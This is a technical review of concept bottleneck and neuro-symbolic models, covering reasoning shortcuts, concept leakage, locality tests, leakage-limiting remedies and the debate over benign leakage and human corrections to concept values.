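Some models learn their concepts with few or no concept labels. In neuro-symbolic models, which combine a neural network with logical rules, people often write the rule that links the concepts to the output. The model then learns concepts that make the rule give the right answers. If several sets of concepts do so, the model can learn a wrong one. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

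Take again the two-door rule, under which the output is "yes" when exactly one door is open, written $y = c_1 \oplus c_2$ (XOR). Suppose the model gets both doors the wrong way round:

| True A | True B | Correct output | Predicted A | Predicted B | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | no | open | open | no |
| closed | open | yes | open | closed | yes |
| open | closed | yes | closed | open | yes |
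| open | open | no | closed | closed | no |

Task accuracy is 100% and concept accuracy is 0%. No amount of further data labelled only with $y$ can reveal the mistake. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) gives the general condition. A shortcut is possible whenever $\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c)$, where $\beta$ is the rule and $\alpha$ is a relabelling of the concepts.

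The same rule allows other shortcuts. If the encoder reads both doors together, it can assign each of the four situations to either of the two concept pairs that give the right answer. This gives $2^4 = 16$ possible assignments, and 15 of them are wrong. If a separate encoder reads each door from its own picture, only the correct assignment and the double negation remain.

The problem also occurs outside XOR. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules that link concepts to outputs. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) mentions self-driving cars, where a model can confuse "pedestrian" with "red light" because the car has to stop for both. This confusion is harmless until the car is in a situation where the difference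 matters.

Bortolotti and colleagues extend the analysis to models that learn the rule as well as the concepts. They say that such a model has the intended semantics if each learned concept matches one true concept, up to reordering and reversible relabelling, and the learned rule undoes those changes. They prove that every model with the best possible fit has the intended semantics, provided that:

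- the input determines the true concepts, and the true concepts determine the output;
- the label predictor cannot become more confident by receiving a mixture of two concept values that imply different outputs;
- no shortcut exists in which every input gets definite concept values.

The definition allows negation, so the model that reports both open doors as closed and closed doors as open would satisfy it. Allowing negation makes sense when the learned concepts have no names and someone later matches them to labelled examples. But the definition is too weak for a variable that an engineer has already named "door open" and used in a safety rule.

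Whether shortcuts exist depends heavily on the task. In one experiment, models learned from the sum of two handwritten digits, using the same encoder to read each digit. If the rules of addition are known, this task has no shortcut, because two 7s must add up to 14, so the encoder must read each one as 7. An ordinary bottleneck model without concept labels reached F1 scores of 0.98 for the output and 0.99 for the digits. When the output was only whether the sum was odd, the same design scored 0.90 for the output and 0.09 for the digits. A different model that received the correct rule in advance scored 0.99 for the output and 0.43 for the digits.

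### When concept labels remove the ambiguity

A few concept labels can help a lot. If each door has its own encoder, one labelled picture of door A open rules out the double negation. If one encoder reads both doors together, it needs a labelled example of each of the four situations, but the labels only have to cover door A because the rule then determines door B. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) similarly uses one labelled image per digit to choose between assignments that fit the outputs equally well.

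Bortolotti and colleagues state that labels for all the true concepts provably rule out wrong concept assignments. This assumes that the labels are correct, that the model fits them perfectly and that the input shows the concepts. Partial labels constrain the assignments less. The proof about concept supervision in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) evaluates the fit only on the labelled concepts and the labelled combinations of values, so other concepts and combinations remain unconstrained unless the rule fixes them.

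A standard CBM has labels for every concept, which protect it from the double negation even under joint training. The correct and negated concepts have the same task loss, so any positive weight $\lambda$ on the concept loss gives the correct ones a lower total loss.

However, a model can learn the correct concepts and still learn the wrong rule for combining them. Bortolotti and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even task with training pairs that were both odd, both even, or odd then even, and test pairs that were even then odd. A model could fit the training data by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, but this gives −1 for the test pairs, a value that never occurred in training. Every version of the model scored at least 0.97 on the kinds of pairs used in training. On the test pairs, the output's F1 score was 0.01 without extra labels, 0.40 with all the concepts labelled,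 and 0.97 when the label predictor was also trained directly on true concepts.

Even complete labels do not determine how the encoder handles combinations of concepts that never occur in training, such as a person without a yellow vest.

### High concept accuracy on bird photographs

Scoring the concepts directly reveals errors that the label predictor might otherwise compensate for. But all the bird photographs of a species share the same concept labels, so a picture of only a bird's head may be labelled with the colour of its legs. A model that predicts this label correctly must be using something other than the legs, so a high score can be a warning sign.

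Saralajew and colleagues found that these species-level labels match the annotations of individual pictures on only about 82% of picture–concept pairs, and on only about 84% of the pairs where the annotators were most certain. An encoder that reproduced the annotations exactly would therefore score about 82%, but an ordinary CBM trained on the species-level labels scored 94.8%. Annotators' mistakes probably explain part of the gap. The rest must come from predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not the picture shows it.

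Accuracy is still not a safe measure when the individual annotations are used. On these annotations, an ordinary CBM had higher concept accuracy than a model restricted to small patches of the picture (80.2% against 74.8%), but it was worse at ranking pictures with a concept above pictures without it (AUC of 0.64 against 0.70).

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, show how correlated concepts make accurate guesses possible. Suppose a model already knows some concepts, and $s$ of their values each occur with probability at least $\beta$ and each predict a further concept with an error of at most $\alpha$. Then the model can predict the further concept without any evidence of its own, with an error of at most

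$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The second term is the chance that none of the clues occurs, assuming they occur independently. With ten clues that each appear in 30% of pictures and are 98% reliable, the bound is $0.02 + 0.7^{10}$, or about 0.05. A model can therefore reach 95% concept accuracy for "striped tail" without using any pixels of the tail.

### Saliency and locality tests

Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for the bird concepts. These heat maps show which parts of a picture most affect an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs. This happened in both joint and independent models, so the task loss cannot fully explain it.

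*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) reports concept accuracies of 95% to 97%, but the relevant pixels were again spread over the whole bird. In the independent model, the most relevant point was on average about 100 pixels from the named part, in pictures 299 pixels wide.

Saliency methods are unreliable, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that they might not suit bottleneck models. A more direct test is to change the picture. Raman and colleagues found that covering the bird part named in the concept with a black patch changed the average concept score by 0.113, while covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model predicted the same tail colour after the tail was covered.

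They also trained models on simple pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently. All the models reached perfect concept and task accuracy. The researchers then searched for the most harmful change to pixels outside a shape's own area. This changed the shape's concept score by at least 0.4 on average, and by 1.0 in a seven-layer model, but such a search can produce pictures that would never occur. When they covered shapes instead, the seven-layer model's concept score changed by 0.50 for the concept's own shape and 0.05 for another. The model therefore mostly used the right evidence, although adversarial changes elsewhere in the picture could still fool it.

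### The dispute over labels and architecture

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) replied in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* that the bird labels cause the poor localisation, not the CBM architecture. They made pictures of three playing cards, with one concept for each card. When the cards appeared in random combinations, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the right card. For a network trained without concept labels, the figure was only 30% to 40%, about the same as if relevance were spread evenly over the three cards.

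Next they used only six fixed hands, so that each hand always had the same concepts, as each bird species does. The two and four of hearts, for instance, always appeared together. For most concepts, the relevance no longer fell on the right card. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than the 99.93% for random cards, so it did not reveal this change.

This is good evidence that the architecture alone does not cause the problem, but better labels do not always solve it. On chest x-rays with labels for each image, the maps differed between concepts, as they should, but no concept had more than about 40% of its relevance inside the areas radiologists outlined.

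Saralajew and colleagues separated the two influences with a network that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The source of a score is then known exactly, without a saliency method. They checked how often this patch lay close to the named part:

| Labels used in training | Head concepts | Body concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Same for the whole species | 80% | 18% |
| Separate for each picture | 59% | 46% |

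With species-level labels, the model used the head as evidence for nearly every concept, presumably because the head identifies the species best. Labeling each picture separately reduced this bias, but concepts for tails and legs still reached only 8% and 4%. The labels are therefore a major cause, as Furby and colleagues argued, but not the only one.

A model's architecture determines which evidence is available to it. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the named part of the bird, the patch-based network's concept scores fell by 0.437, against about 0.08 for a random blur. In a concept embedding model, which uses the whole picture, the concept scores fell by only 0.034, even though the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading those concepts would have seen almost no sign of what had changed the prediction. The two models use different score scales, so only the comparisons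 within each model are meaningful. Later designs such as *SL-CBM* (2026) include a map for each concept, trained to highlight the relevant region.

A concept that fails a locality test may still be accurate wherever the usual correlations hold, since a model can infer the tail colour of many birds from the rest of the body. Passing the test does not prove that a concept is faithful either. A yellow vest is in the same place as the person wearing it, so a map of the image regions a vest detector uses would also look right for "person". To tell the two apart, engineers need pictures of people without vests and of vests without people.

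## Limiting leakage with hard and compressed bottlenecks

Locality tests and better labels help engineers check whether a concept variable tracks the property it is named after, but they do not stop it from carrying extra information. To reduce leakage, researchers restrict the concept layer by allowing only yes-or-no values, penalising extra information during training, or limiting which concepts each decision can use. None of these restrictions can fix a concept that tracks the wrong property, such as a "person" concept that detects yellow vests.

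### Hard concepts and independent training

Passing on only hard values removes the small differences between scores that leaked information in the two-coin example. Independent training also protects against leakage because a label predictor trained without the encoder's outputs cannot learn to use information hidden in them.

Parisini and colleagues hold that a model with both protections cannot leak. Mahinpei and colleagues, however, found that even random hard concepts capture a lot about the data. They took pictures of the handwritten digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values, and defined each concept as lying on one side of a boundary. They then trained networks to predict from these concepts whether the digit was even:

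| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The hard values here appear to be the true ones, not an encoder's thresholded predictions. If so, the middle column is the baseline that definitions of leakage subtract, and only the surplus in the last column is leakage. The random concepts were informative because all their weights on the pixels were positive. Each concept roughly indicated whether a digit had less than a certain amount of ink, and a 0 or a 6 usually has more ink than a 1 or a 7. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Parisini and colleagues, but it shows that a list of hard concepts can predict the output well without meaning anything to a person.

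An encoder's hard predictions could leak a bird's species, because 112 yes-or-no values can hold far more than the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species. An encoder could use just eight of the concepts to encode a species number. It would get about half of those eight wrong, or four in 112, which is a concept error of 3.6%. Koh and colleagues' independent and sequential models had a concept error of 3.4%, so a low concept error would not rule out such a code.

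Independent training doesn't reward the encoder for encoding extra information about the label in its concept values, but its mistakes may still correlate with the label. Suppose there are 112 yes-or-no concepts, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no" regardless of a yes-or-no label. Suppose also that the encoder gets each concept right 90% of the time and that its wrong values always match the label. Each hard value then matches the label 60% of the time instead of 50%. Each value carries only 0.03 bits of information about the label, but a majority vote over all 112 gives the right label about 98% of the time.

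A label predictor trained on the encoder's hard outputs could learn to take this vote, but one trained on true concepts would not, because those concepts were useless for the task. So Parisini and colleagues are right that independent training prevents a label predictor from learning to exploit a leak, but the hard values can still contain one under the mutual-information definitions. The dispute is partly about how to define leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) defines it as the information that soft concepts add about the output once the hard ones are known, and by that definition hard concepts cannot leak.

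### Predicting concepts one after another

Hard models are usually less accurate than soft ones. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez give two reasons in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022): the concept list may be incomplete, and the encoder predicts each concept separately.

Separate predictions cause trouble when concepts depend on each other. Suppose a blurry picture shows an animal with either fur or scales, and each is equally likely. The encoder gives both concepts a probability of 0.5. The hard models of Havasi and colleagues draw 200 lists of yes-or-no values from such probabilities, run the label predictor on each list and average the results. Here, half of the lists would describe an animal with both fur and scales or with neither. (Because of the averaging, the final output still varies with the probabilities, which it would not do if the model simply thresholded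 them.)

Their solution is an autoregressive encoder, which predicts each concept from the input and all the concepts before it:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

If the model draws "fur", it can then give "scales" a probability of zero. Interventions need an extra step, because correcting a late concept should also change the earlier ones. The model weights each drawn list of concepts by the probability it would have assigned to the corrected values. If a person marks "scales" as present, every list that already contains "fur" gets a weight of zero.

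Havasi and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a patient's early warning score (0 to 15) from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Their concept accuracy is strict and counts an example only if every concept is right:

| Model | Hospital, all concepts right | Hospital, score right | Birds, all concepts right | Birds, species right |
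|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model nearly closed the accuracy gap on birds and had the best score on the hospital task. It also responded best to interventions on both tasks, while the soft sequential and joint models got worse.

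The 20-point gap in bird concept scores between the soft independent model and the plain hard model is probably due to training length, since the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. Leakage cannot explain the gap, because both models train their encoders on the same objective. On the hospital data, where both trained for 20 passes, they got the same concept score.

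The autoregressive model's 81.4% has another likely explanation. Every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so an encoder that identifies the species from the first few concepts can predict the rest from the labels it learned for that species, without checking whether, for example, the tail in the picture is striped. It would then get all 112 concepts right about as often as it gets the species right, and the two figures differ by only 0.3 points.

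The method also takes longer to train. On the hospital data, each pass took 173 seconds instead of 27, and on the bird data it took 83 instead of 51.

### Unnamed concepts as a side channel

To handle incomplete concept lists, Havasi and colleagues added unnamed yes-or-no variables $z$, 20 for the hospital task and 100 for the birds. The encoder predicts them from the input, and their only training signal is the task error. $z$ is meant to carry the information missing from the concept list, so that the named concepts do not have to encode it.

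A small extra network estimates $z$ from the named concepts alone, which lets users switch the side channel off. When the researchers withheld some of the concepts in training, the model with the side channel on was about as accurate as a soft joint model. With the channel off, it was about as accurate as a hard model without a side channel, so the gain came through $z$. Interventions still worked, though less well for bird models trained with only one or two groups of concepts.

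Comparing the two modes also gives an estimate of how complete the concept list is:

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)}.$$

This score is the share of the available information about the output that the concepts contain. For example, if the output is the number of heads in two fair coin tosses and the only concept is the result of the first toss, the concept contains 0.5 of the 1.5 bits, so the score is one third. A trained model can only estimate the score, because it may miss some of the information in the input.

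The side channel moves the unexplained information to a known place, but nobody can interpret it. A hundred binary variables can also encode much more than the species, and nothing in the training objective prevents them from duplicating a named concept.

### A penalty on what the concept does not explain

Hard values limit a variable's capacity without regard to its content. Almudévar and colleagues instead penalise the unwanted content directly, in a design they call a Minimal CBM. Once the true concept $C_j$ is known, the input should reveal nothing more about the variable $Z_j$, so $I(Z_j;X \mid C_j)$ should be zero. This quantity compares two distributions:

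$$I(Z_j;X \mid C_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z_j \mid x)}{p(z_j \mid c_j)}\right].$$

The encoder adds random noise to its output, so $p(z_j \mid x)$ is the spread of values for one picture, and $p(z_j \mid c_j)$ is the spread over all pictures with the same concept value. The second is hard to compute, so they introduce a simple stand-in, $q(z_j \mid c_j)$. Multiplying and dividing by it inside the logarithm gives

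$$I(Z_j;X \mid C_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p(z_j \mid c_j)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, so the first term alone is an upper bound on the leak, and training can push that bound down. If $p(z_j \mid x)$ and $q$ are both bell curves with variance $\sigma^2$, the bound becomes a squared distance:

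$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_j(x) - t(c_j))^2\big].$$

Here, $f_j(x)$ is the encoder's output before noise, and the target $t(c_j)$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The training loss adds this squared distance, multiplied by a weight $\gamma$, to the joint CBM loss.

The warehouse encoder that gives "person" a logit of 5 for a yellow vest and 6 for a grey coat would have squared distances of 4 and 9 from the target of 3. It can bring both distances to zero only by giving the two people the same logit. The noise is also needed, because without it the encoder could still distinguish them with logits of 3.00 and 3.01.

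Small amounts of leakage per concept can still add up, though. With $\sigma = 1$ and an average squared distance of 0.1, the bound allows 0.05 nats per concept, or about 0.07 bits. Over 112 concepts that is about 8 bits, enough to identify the species. The scores can also still carry uncertainty under the penalty. If a picture is ambiguous and the concept has probability $p$, the output with the lowest expected squared distance is $3(2p-1)$, so a "person" score that stays near zero at night can still reveal that it is night.

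Almudévar and colleagues left some factors of each picture out of the concept list and measured how much the concept variables revealed about them. The leakage figures below are the share of uncertainty about task-relevant unnamed factors that the variables remove, beyond what the true concepts remove:

| Pictures | Leakage, ordinary CBM | Leakage, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary CBM | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
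|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Rooms (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The drop to 24.9% on MPI3D is what a bottleneck without leakage should produce. The task was to name an object's shape, and the researchers chose pictures in which the shape depends on both the named concepts and the object's horizontal position, which had no concept. A hard autoregressive model got 24.2%, so 24.9% is probably close to the best that the concepts allow. The ordinary CBM's other 75 points came from leakage.

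The penalty barely worked on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that the encoder may not be powerful enough for such varied images. Ambiguity may also contribute, since concept accuracy was only about 85%.

With a weaker penalty on the room pictures, leakage was only 2.5%, but task accuracy was still 100%. The unnamed factors were the colours of the floor and wall, and the task was to name the shape of an object in the room. The shape is visible in the picture, so the encoder could pass on the answer directly while encoding little about the colours. A low score on this measure therefore does not show that the model has stopped relying on leakage.

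The penalty worked best on information that is useless for the task. Ordinary CBMs retained some information about an object's vertical position (7.4%) and the orientation of a room (20.6%), and the penalty reduced both to zero at every strength tested. CTL and ICL can miss this kind of leak, such as the "person" score that varies with clothing. The penalty lowered concept accuracy by at most half a point on the three sets of photographs.

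In most of the same tests, the hard autoregressive model leaked slightly more than an ordinary CBM. But the researchers measured this leakage in the encoder's values before they were converted to yes or no, and the label predictor never receives those earlier values.

### A penalty on all information about the input

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise everything that the predicted concepts reveal about the input. That total has two parts:

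$$I(X;\hat C) = I(C;\hat C) + I(X;\hat C \mid C).$$

The first part is the information about the true concepts that the variables are supposed to carry, and only the second is unwanted. The penalty discourages both, so the concept and task losses have to preserve the first.

On birds, adding the penalty to a soft joint model raised species accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7% and concept accuracy from 95.6% to 96.1%. The Oracle Impurity Score, which measures leakage between concepts, fell from 4.69 to 2.01. On the animal photographs, the penalty raised the soft joint model's task accuracy from 87.6% to 87.8% but lowered a hard joint model's from 85.3% to 84.5%.

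It is unclear why the penalty helps. Galliamov and colleagues estimated how much information the concepts held about the input, and found less in ordinary CBMs than in penalised ones. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful information and keep noise. That is possible, but it would mean that the improvement does not come from reducing the quantity the penalty targets. Tests of six penalty weights were also inconclusive, and Parisini and colleagues found the impurity score used here too unstable to distinguish many models.

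### Confining leakage to parts of a decision tree

Ragkousis and Parbhoo accept some leakage but restrict where it can occur. They first train a decision tree on true hard concepts, so each path through it is a series of yes-or-no questions. Each path ends at a group of examples that the tree has stopped dividing. They then let a second, smaller tree split that group further, using the encoder's probabilities for the concepts on the path. Both trees have the same minimum group size, so the extra splits should come from the added information in the probabilities.

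For example, two species of woodpecker had the same answers to every question in the first tree. The second tree separated them by whether the encoder gave "solid breast pattern" a probability below 70%.

The size of a leak is the drop in entropy from such a split. A group with equal numbers of two species has an entropy of 1 bit. If a split divides it into two equal groups, each 90% one species, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so the leak is 0.53 bits. In a small test with three handwritten digits, three of the 15 paths gained extra splits, and the largest leak was 0.23 bits. When the probabilities came from a jointly trained encoder, the split on that path leaked 0.97 bits.

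With this method, an engineer can see which decisions depend on leaked information, which a single score for the whole model cannot show. But the method loses most of the accuracy that leakage provides. With 45 of the 112 bird concepts, the hard tree identified 46.5% of the birds and the mixed version 47.4%, while a tree that could use probabilities everywhere identified 55.6%. The search also considers one split at a time, so it can miss a code that is useful only when several concepts are combined.

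### Dividing the concepts over a hierarchy

In post-hoc CBMs, random concepts can also work nearly as well as named ones. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) try to prevent this by dividing the concepts over a tree of classes. The first branching point might separate animals from vehicles, and a later one cats from dogs. Each branching point has its own small set of concepts, and the probability of a class is the product of the probabilities of the branches leading to it.

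They argue that the tree makes random concepts less useful. Suppose each picture is described by $d$ numbers and the classes are linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries can divide them. A single layer without the tree needs on the order of $d$ random concepts to keep the classes separable. In a tree with $m$ branching points, each point needs about $d$ of its own, so the tree needs on the order of $md$ in total.

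The argument is informal and assumes that the concept vectors are random and that every branching point must separate its classes completely. On CIFAR-10, with 512 numbers per picture and four branching points, the protection was clear only when there were few concepts. With 64 random concepts in total, the tree reached 76.0% accuracy and a flat layer 89.8%. With 512 concepts, they reached 90.4% and 92.6%, although by this argument the tree should need around 2,000 for full separation.

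The assumption of randomness is the bigger problem, because in practice Wang and Paschke search a long list of candidates for the concepts that best predict the classes. This selection can favour a vector that happens to separate two classes well, whatever its name means. In their examples, a picture of bowling activated "colored cue ball markings", and a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk activated "child-sized cleaning tool".

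Named concepts matter more with the tree than with a flat layer. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the tree's accuracy was 72.9% with named concepts and 69.6% with random ones, while the flat layer's was about 73% with either. The tree also used an average of 339 concepts per class, compared with about 860 for the flat layer, so a person has fewer to check. However, the tree has to be fixed in advance, which suits animals and vehicles better than tasks without a natural hierarchy.

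### The remedies compared

The accuracies in each row come from a single study and should not be compared across rows.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts, independent training | Differences between scores, and the chance to learn a code in them | Mistakes that correlate with the label | Birds: 82.7% (soft joint) to 79.5% |
| Hard autoregressive concepts | Impossible combinations of concepts | Guessing one concept from others | Birds: 82.7% (soft joint) to 81.7% |
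| Unnamed side channel | The need to hide missing information in named concepts | An unreadable path to the output | About equal to soft joint with the channel on |
| Minimal CBM | Information that a variable's own concept does not explain | Uncertainty, and most of the leakage on CIFAR-10 | Birds: 77.6% to 73.5%; MPI3D: 99.9% to 24.9% |
| Penalty on all input information | Some leakage between concepts | An unknown amount, measured by an unstable score | Birds: 70.8% to 72.7% |
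| Hard tree with soft extensions | Leakage on most paths | Leakage on the extended paths | Birds, 45 concepts: 55.6% (sequential) to 47.4% |
| Concepts divided over a hierarchy | Much of the benefit of random concepts when there are few | Useful concepts with the wrong names | ImageNet: 72.9% with or without the tree |

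## Incomplete concept sets and the defence of some leakage

Removing leakage reduces accuracy most when the named concepts leave out something the task needs, such as the object's horizontal position in the MPI3D pictures. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real concept sets have gaps like this, so researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

### Complete concept sets

A concept set is complete if the input adds little or no information about the correct output once the true concepts are known, so that $I(Y;X\mid C)$ is close to zero.

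A classifier that sorts pictures of animals into reptiles and mammals might use only the concepts "four legs" and "long tail". A lizard and a mouse have the same values for both. If half of the animals with four legs and a long tail are reptiles, the concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the class of each one. Looking at the picture removes that uncertainty, and so does adding the concept "scales".

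A concept set can be complete even if its concepts do not determine the output. If two species look identical in photographs, neither the concepts nor the image can distinguish them, so $I(Y;X\mid C)$ can still be zero.

### The argument for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's argument has four steps:

1. Real concept sets are usually incomplete. Labels are expensive, and designers cannot foresee every concept that a task will need. Language models can propose concepts, but the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.
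2. A model without leakage cannot supply the missing information, so it is less accurate than the input would allow.
3. People will not accept this loss in return for a more interpretable model. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in support.
4. A useful model therefore needs some way for the missing information to reach the label predictor, and this is task leakage.

The argument that an incomplete concept set lowers accuracy is sound, at least if the encoder already predicts the named concepts well. The claim about what people will accept is weaker. It may be true of most users, but someone who has to certify a warehouse robot might well prefer a robot that stops too often to one whose decisions nobody can trace. Engineers can also sometimes add the missing concept, as with "scales", but they first have to notice that it is missing.

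### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga does not defend all leakage. The definition of benign leakage splits each concept's representation $\hat C_i$ into a named part $\bar C_i$, which an intervention overwrites, and a remainder $R_i$, which it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

$$\text{sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C),$$

$$\text{localization:}\quad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}).$$

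Here $R$ is all the remainders together, and the subscript $-i$ means every concept except the $i$-th. Sufficiency requires the remainders to hold all the information about the output that is in the input but not in the true concepts. Localization requires each named part to add as much information about the output, given the rest of the layer, as its true concept adds given the other true concepts. If the remainder held a second copy of "person", the named part for "person" would add nothing, and localization would fail.

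To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the joint training loss. It is the task loss after an intervention on every concept:

$$L_{int} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(c, \psi(x)),\, y\big)\big].$$

In this form, for a model with a side channel, the label predictor receives the true concepts $c$ and the side channel's output $\psi(x)$. The predictor never receives this combination in ordinary joint training, so it can learn to rely on the side channel and ignore the concepts.

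A short proof connects this loss to sufficiency. With the best possible label predictor and the usual logarithmic loss, $L_{int}$ equals

$$H(Y\mid C,R) = H(Y\mid C) - I(Y;R\mid C).$$

Training cannot change $H(Y\mid C)$, which depends only on the data, so minimising the loss maximises $I(Y;R\mid C)$. The proof assumes that interventions are already localised.

Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept where the intervention puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. One experiment supports this. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its units with true concept values during training and applied $L_{int}$. When they were not overwritten, those units then predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, which is well above chance but far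 below what a model trained on concept labels achieves.

### The test with 22 bird concepts

The main experiment uses the bird photographs with 7 of the 28 attribute groups, chosen at random. These groups contain 22 concepts, covering features such as bill shape and breast colour but not wing colour. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independently trained CBM, which should leak very little, with a model trained with $L_{int}$ that has 500 unnamed units beside the 22 named ones.

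| | Independent CBM | 500 extra units, with $L_{int}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The leaky model also did better over the whole range of interventions, from no corrected concepts to all. Without $L_{int}$, correcting concepts did not improve a model with this many extra units.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the concept weights in the two linear label predictors. On average, 4.31 of the five concepts with the largest weights for a species in the leaky model were also in the top five for that species in the independent CBM. The overlap was 4.45 between two independent CBMs trained from different random starts, but only 2.01 between the independent CBM and a leaky model without $L_{int}$.

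Adding $L_{int}$ also made models with side channels respond to corrections on four other datasets. It worked less well when the leaked information was in the concept scores themselves, because correcting a score erases that information. On animal photographs with 9 concepts, a joint CBM trained with $L_{int}$ beat the independent CBM before any corrections, but the first corrections lowered its accuracy.

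### Missing concepts or wrong ones?

Most of the 26-point gap on the birds probably has a cause other than missing concepts. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) also gave the true concepts to a linear label predictor. Its performance shows roughly how well the named concepts could predict the label if the encoder made no mistakes.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
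|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor with true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Hard CBM | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Network without a bottleneck | 64.8% | 92.5% |

On the birds, true values for the 22 concepts would identify 84.9% of the pictures, more than any of the models managed unaided. The hard CBM loses 37 points because its encoder gets concepts wrong, and at most 15 because concepts are missing. The extra units therefore seem to help mainly by making up for unreliable concept predictions. (The true values are again the species' majority-vote attributes, so even a very good encoder might not reach 84.9%.)

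The animal photographs fit Espinosa Zarlenga's argument better. A linear predictor reaches only 76.2% accuracy even with perfect concepts, while an ordinary network reaches 92.5%, so the photographs contain a lot of useful information that the nine concepts leave out.

### Corrections can still do harm

Benign leakage does not guarantee that corrections help. For example, the warehouse encoder might always predict the opposite of the correct value for "person" when the lights are off, while an extra unit records whether they are off. The label predictor learns to use the concept as given in the light and reverse it in the dark, so the robot's decisions are always correct. If a worker sees somebody standing in the aisle in the dark and corrects "person" from 0 to 1, the label predictor reverses the corrected value and the robot drives when it should stop.

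Both conditions hold exactly in this example, provided that people are equally likely to be there in the light and in the dark. The true concept determines the output, so the extra unit adds no information, and the predicted concept also determines it once the lighting is known. $L_{int}$ would penalise this label predictor, but with hard values no other label predictor could be right both before and after a correction, because in the dark "person = 1" means an empty aisle if the encoder set it and a person if the worker did.

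Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, prove more generally that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. This is consistent with the original paper, which grants that a model's response to corrections also depends on its label predictor. But an engineer cannot certify corrections as safe by measuring localization and sufficiency.

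$L_{int}$ also trains the model only for the case where someone corrects every concept. Verghese and colleagues tested this on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, correcting the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. Without $L_{int}$, correcting all 50 raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With it, correcting all 50 lowered the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss still rose above its uncorrected level at some point.

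Their remedy is a further loss that penalises each harmful step:

$$L_{mono} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S)\big].$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the task loss on one example after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. The training procedure samples $S$ and $i$ at random. Adding this loss cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004, with almost no change in task accuracy. The remaining harm is thus very small on average, though an average can hide a serious error on a single picture.

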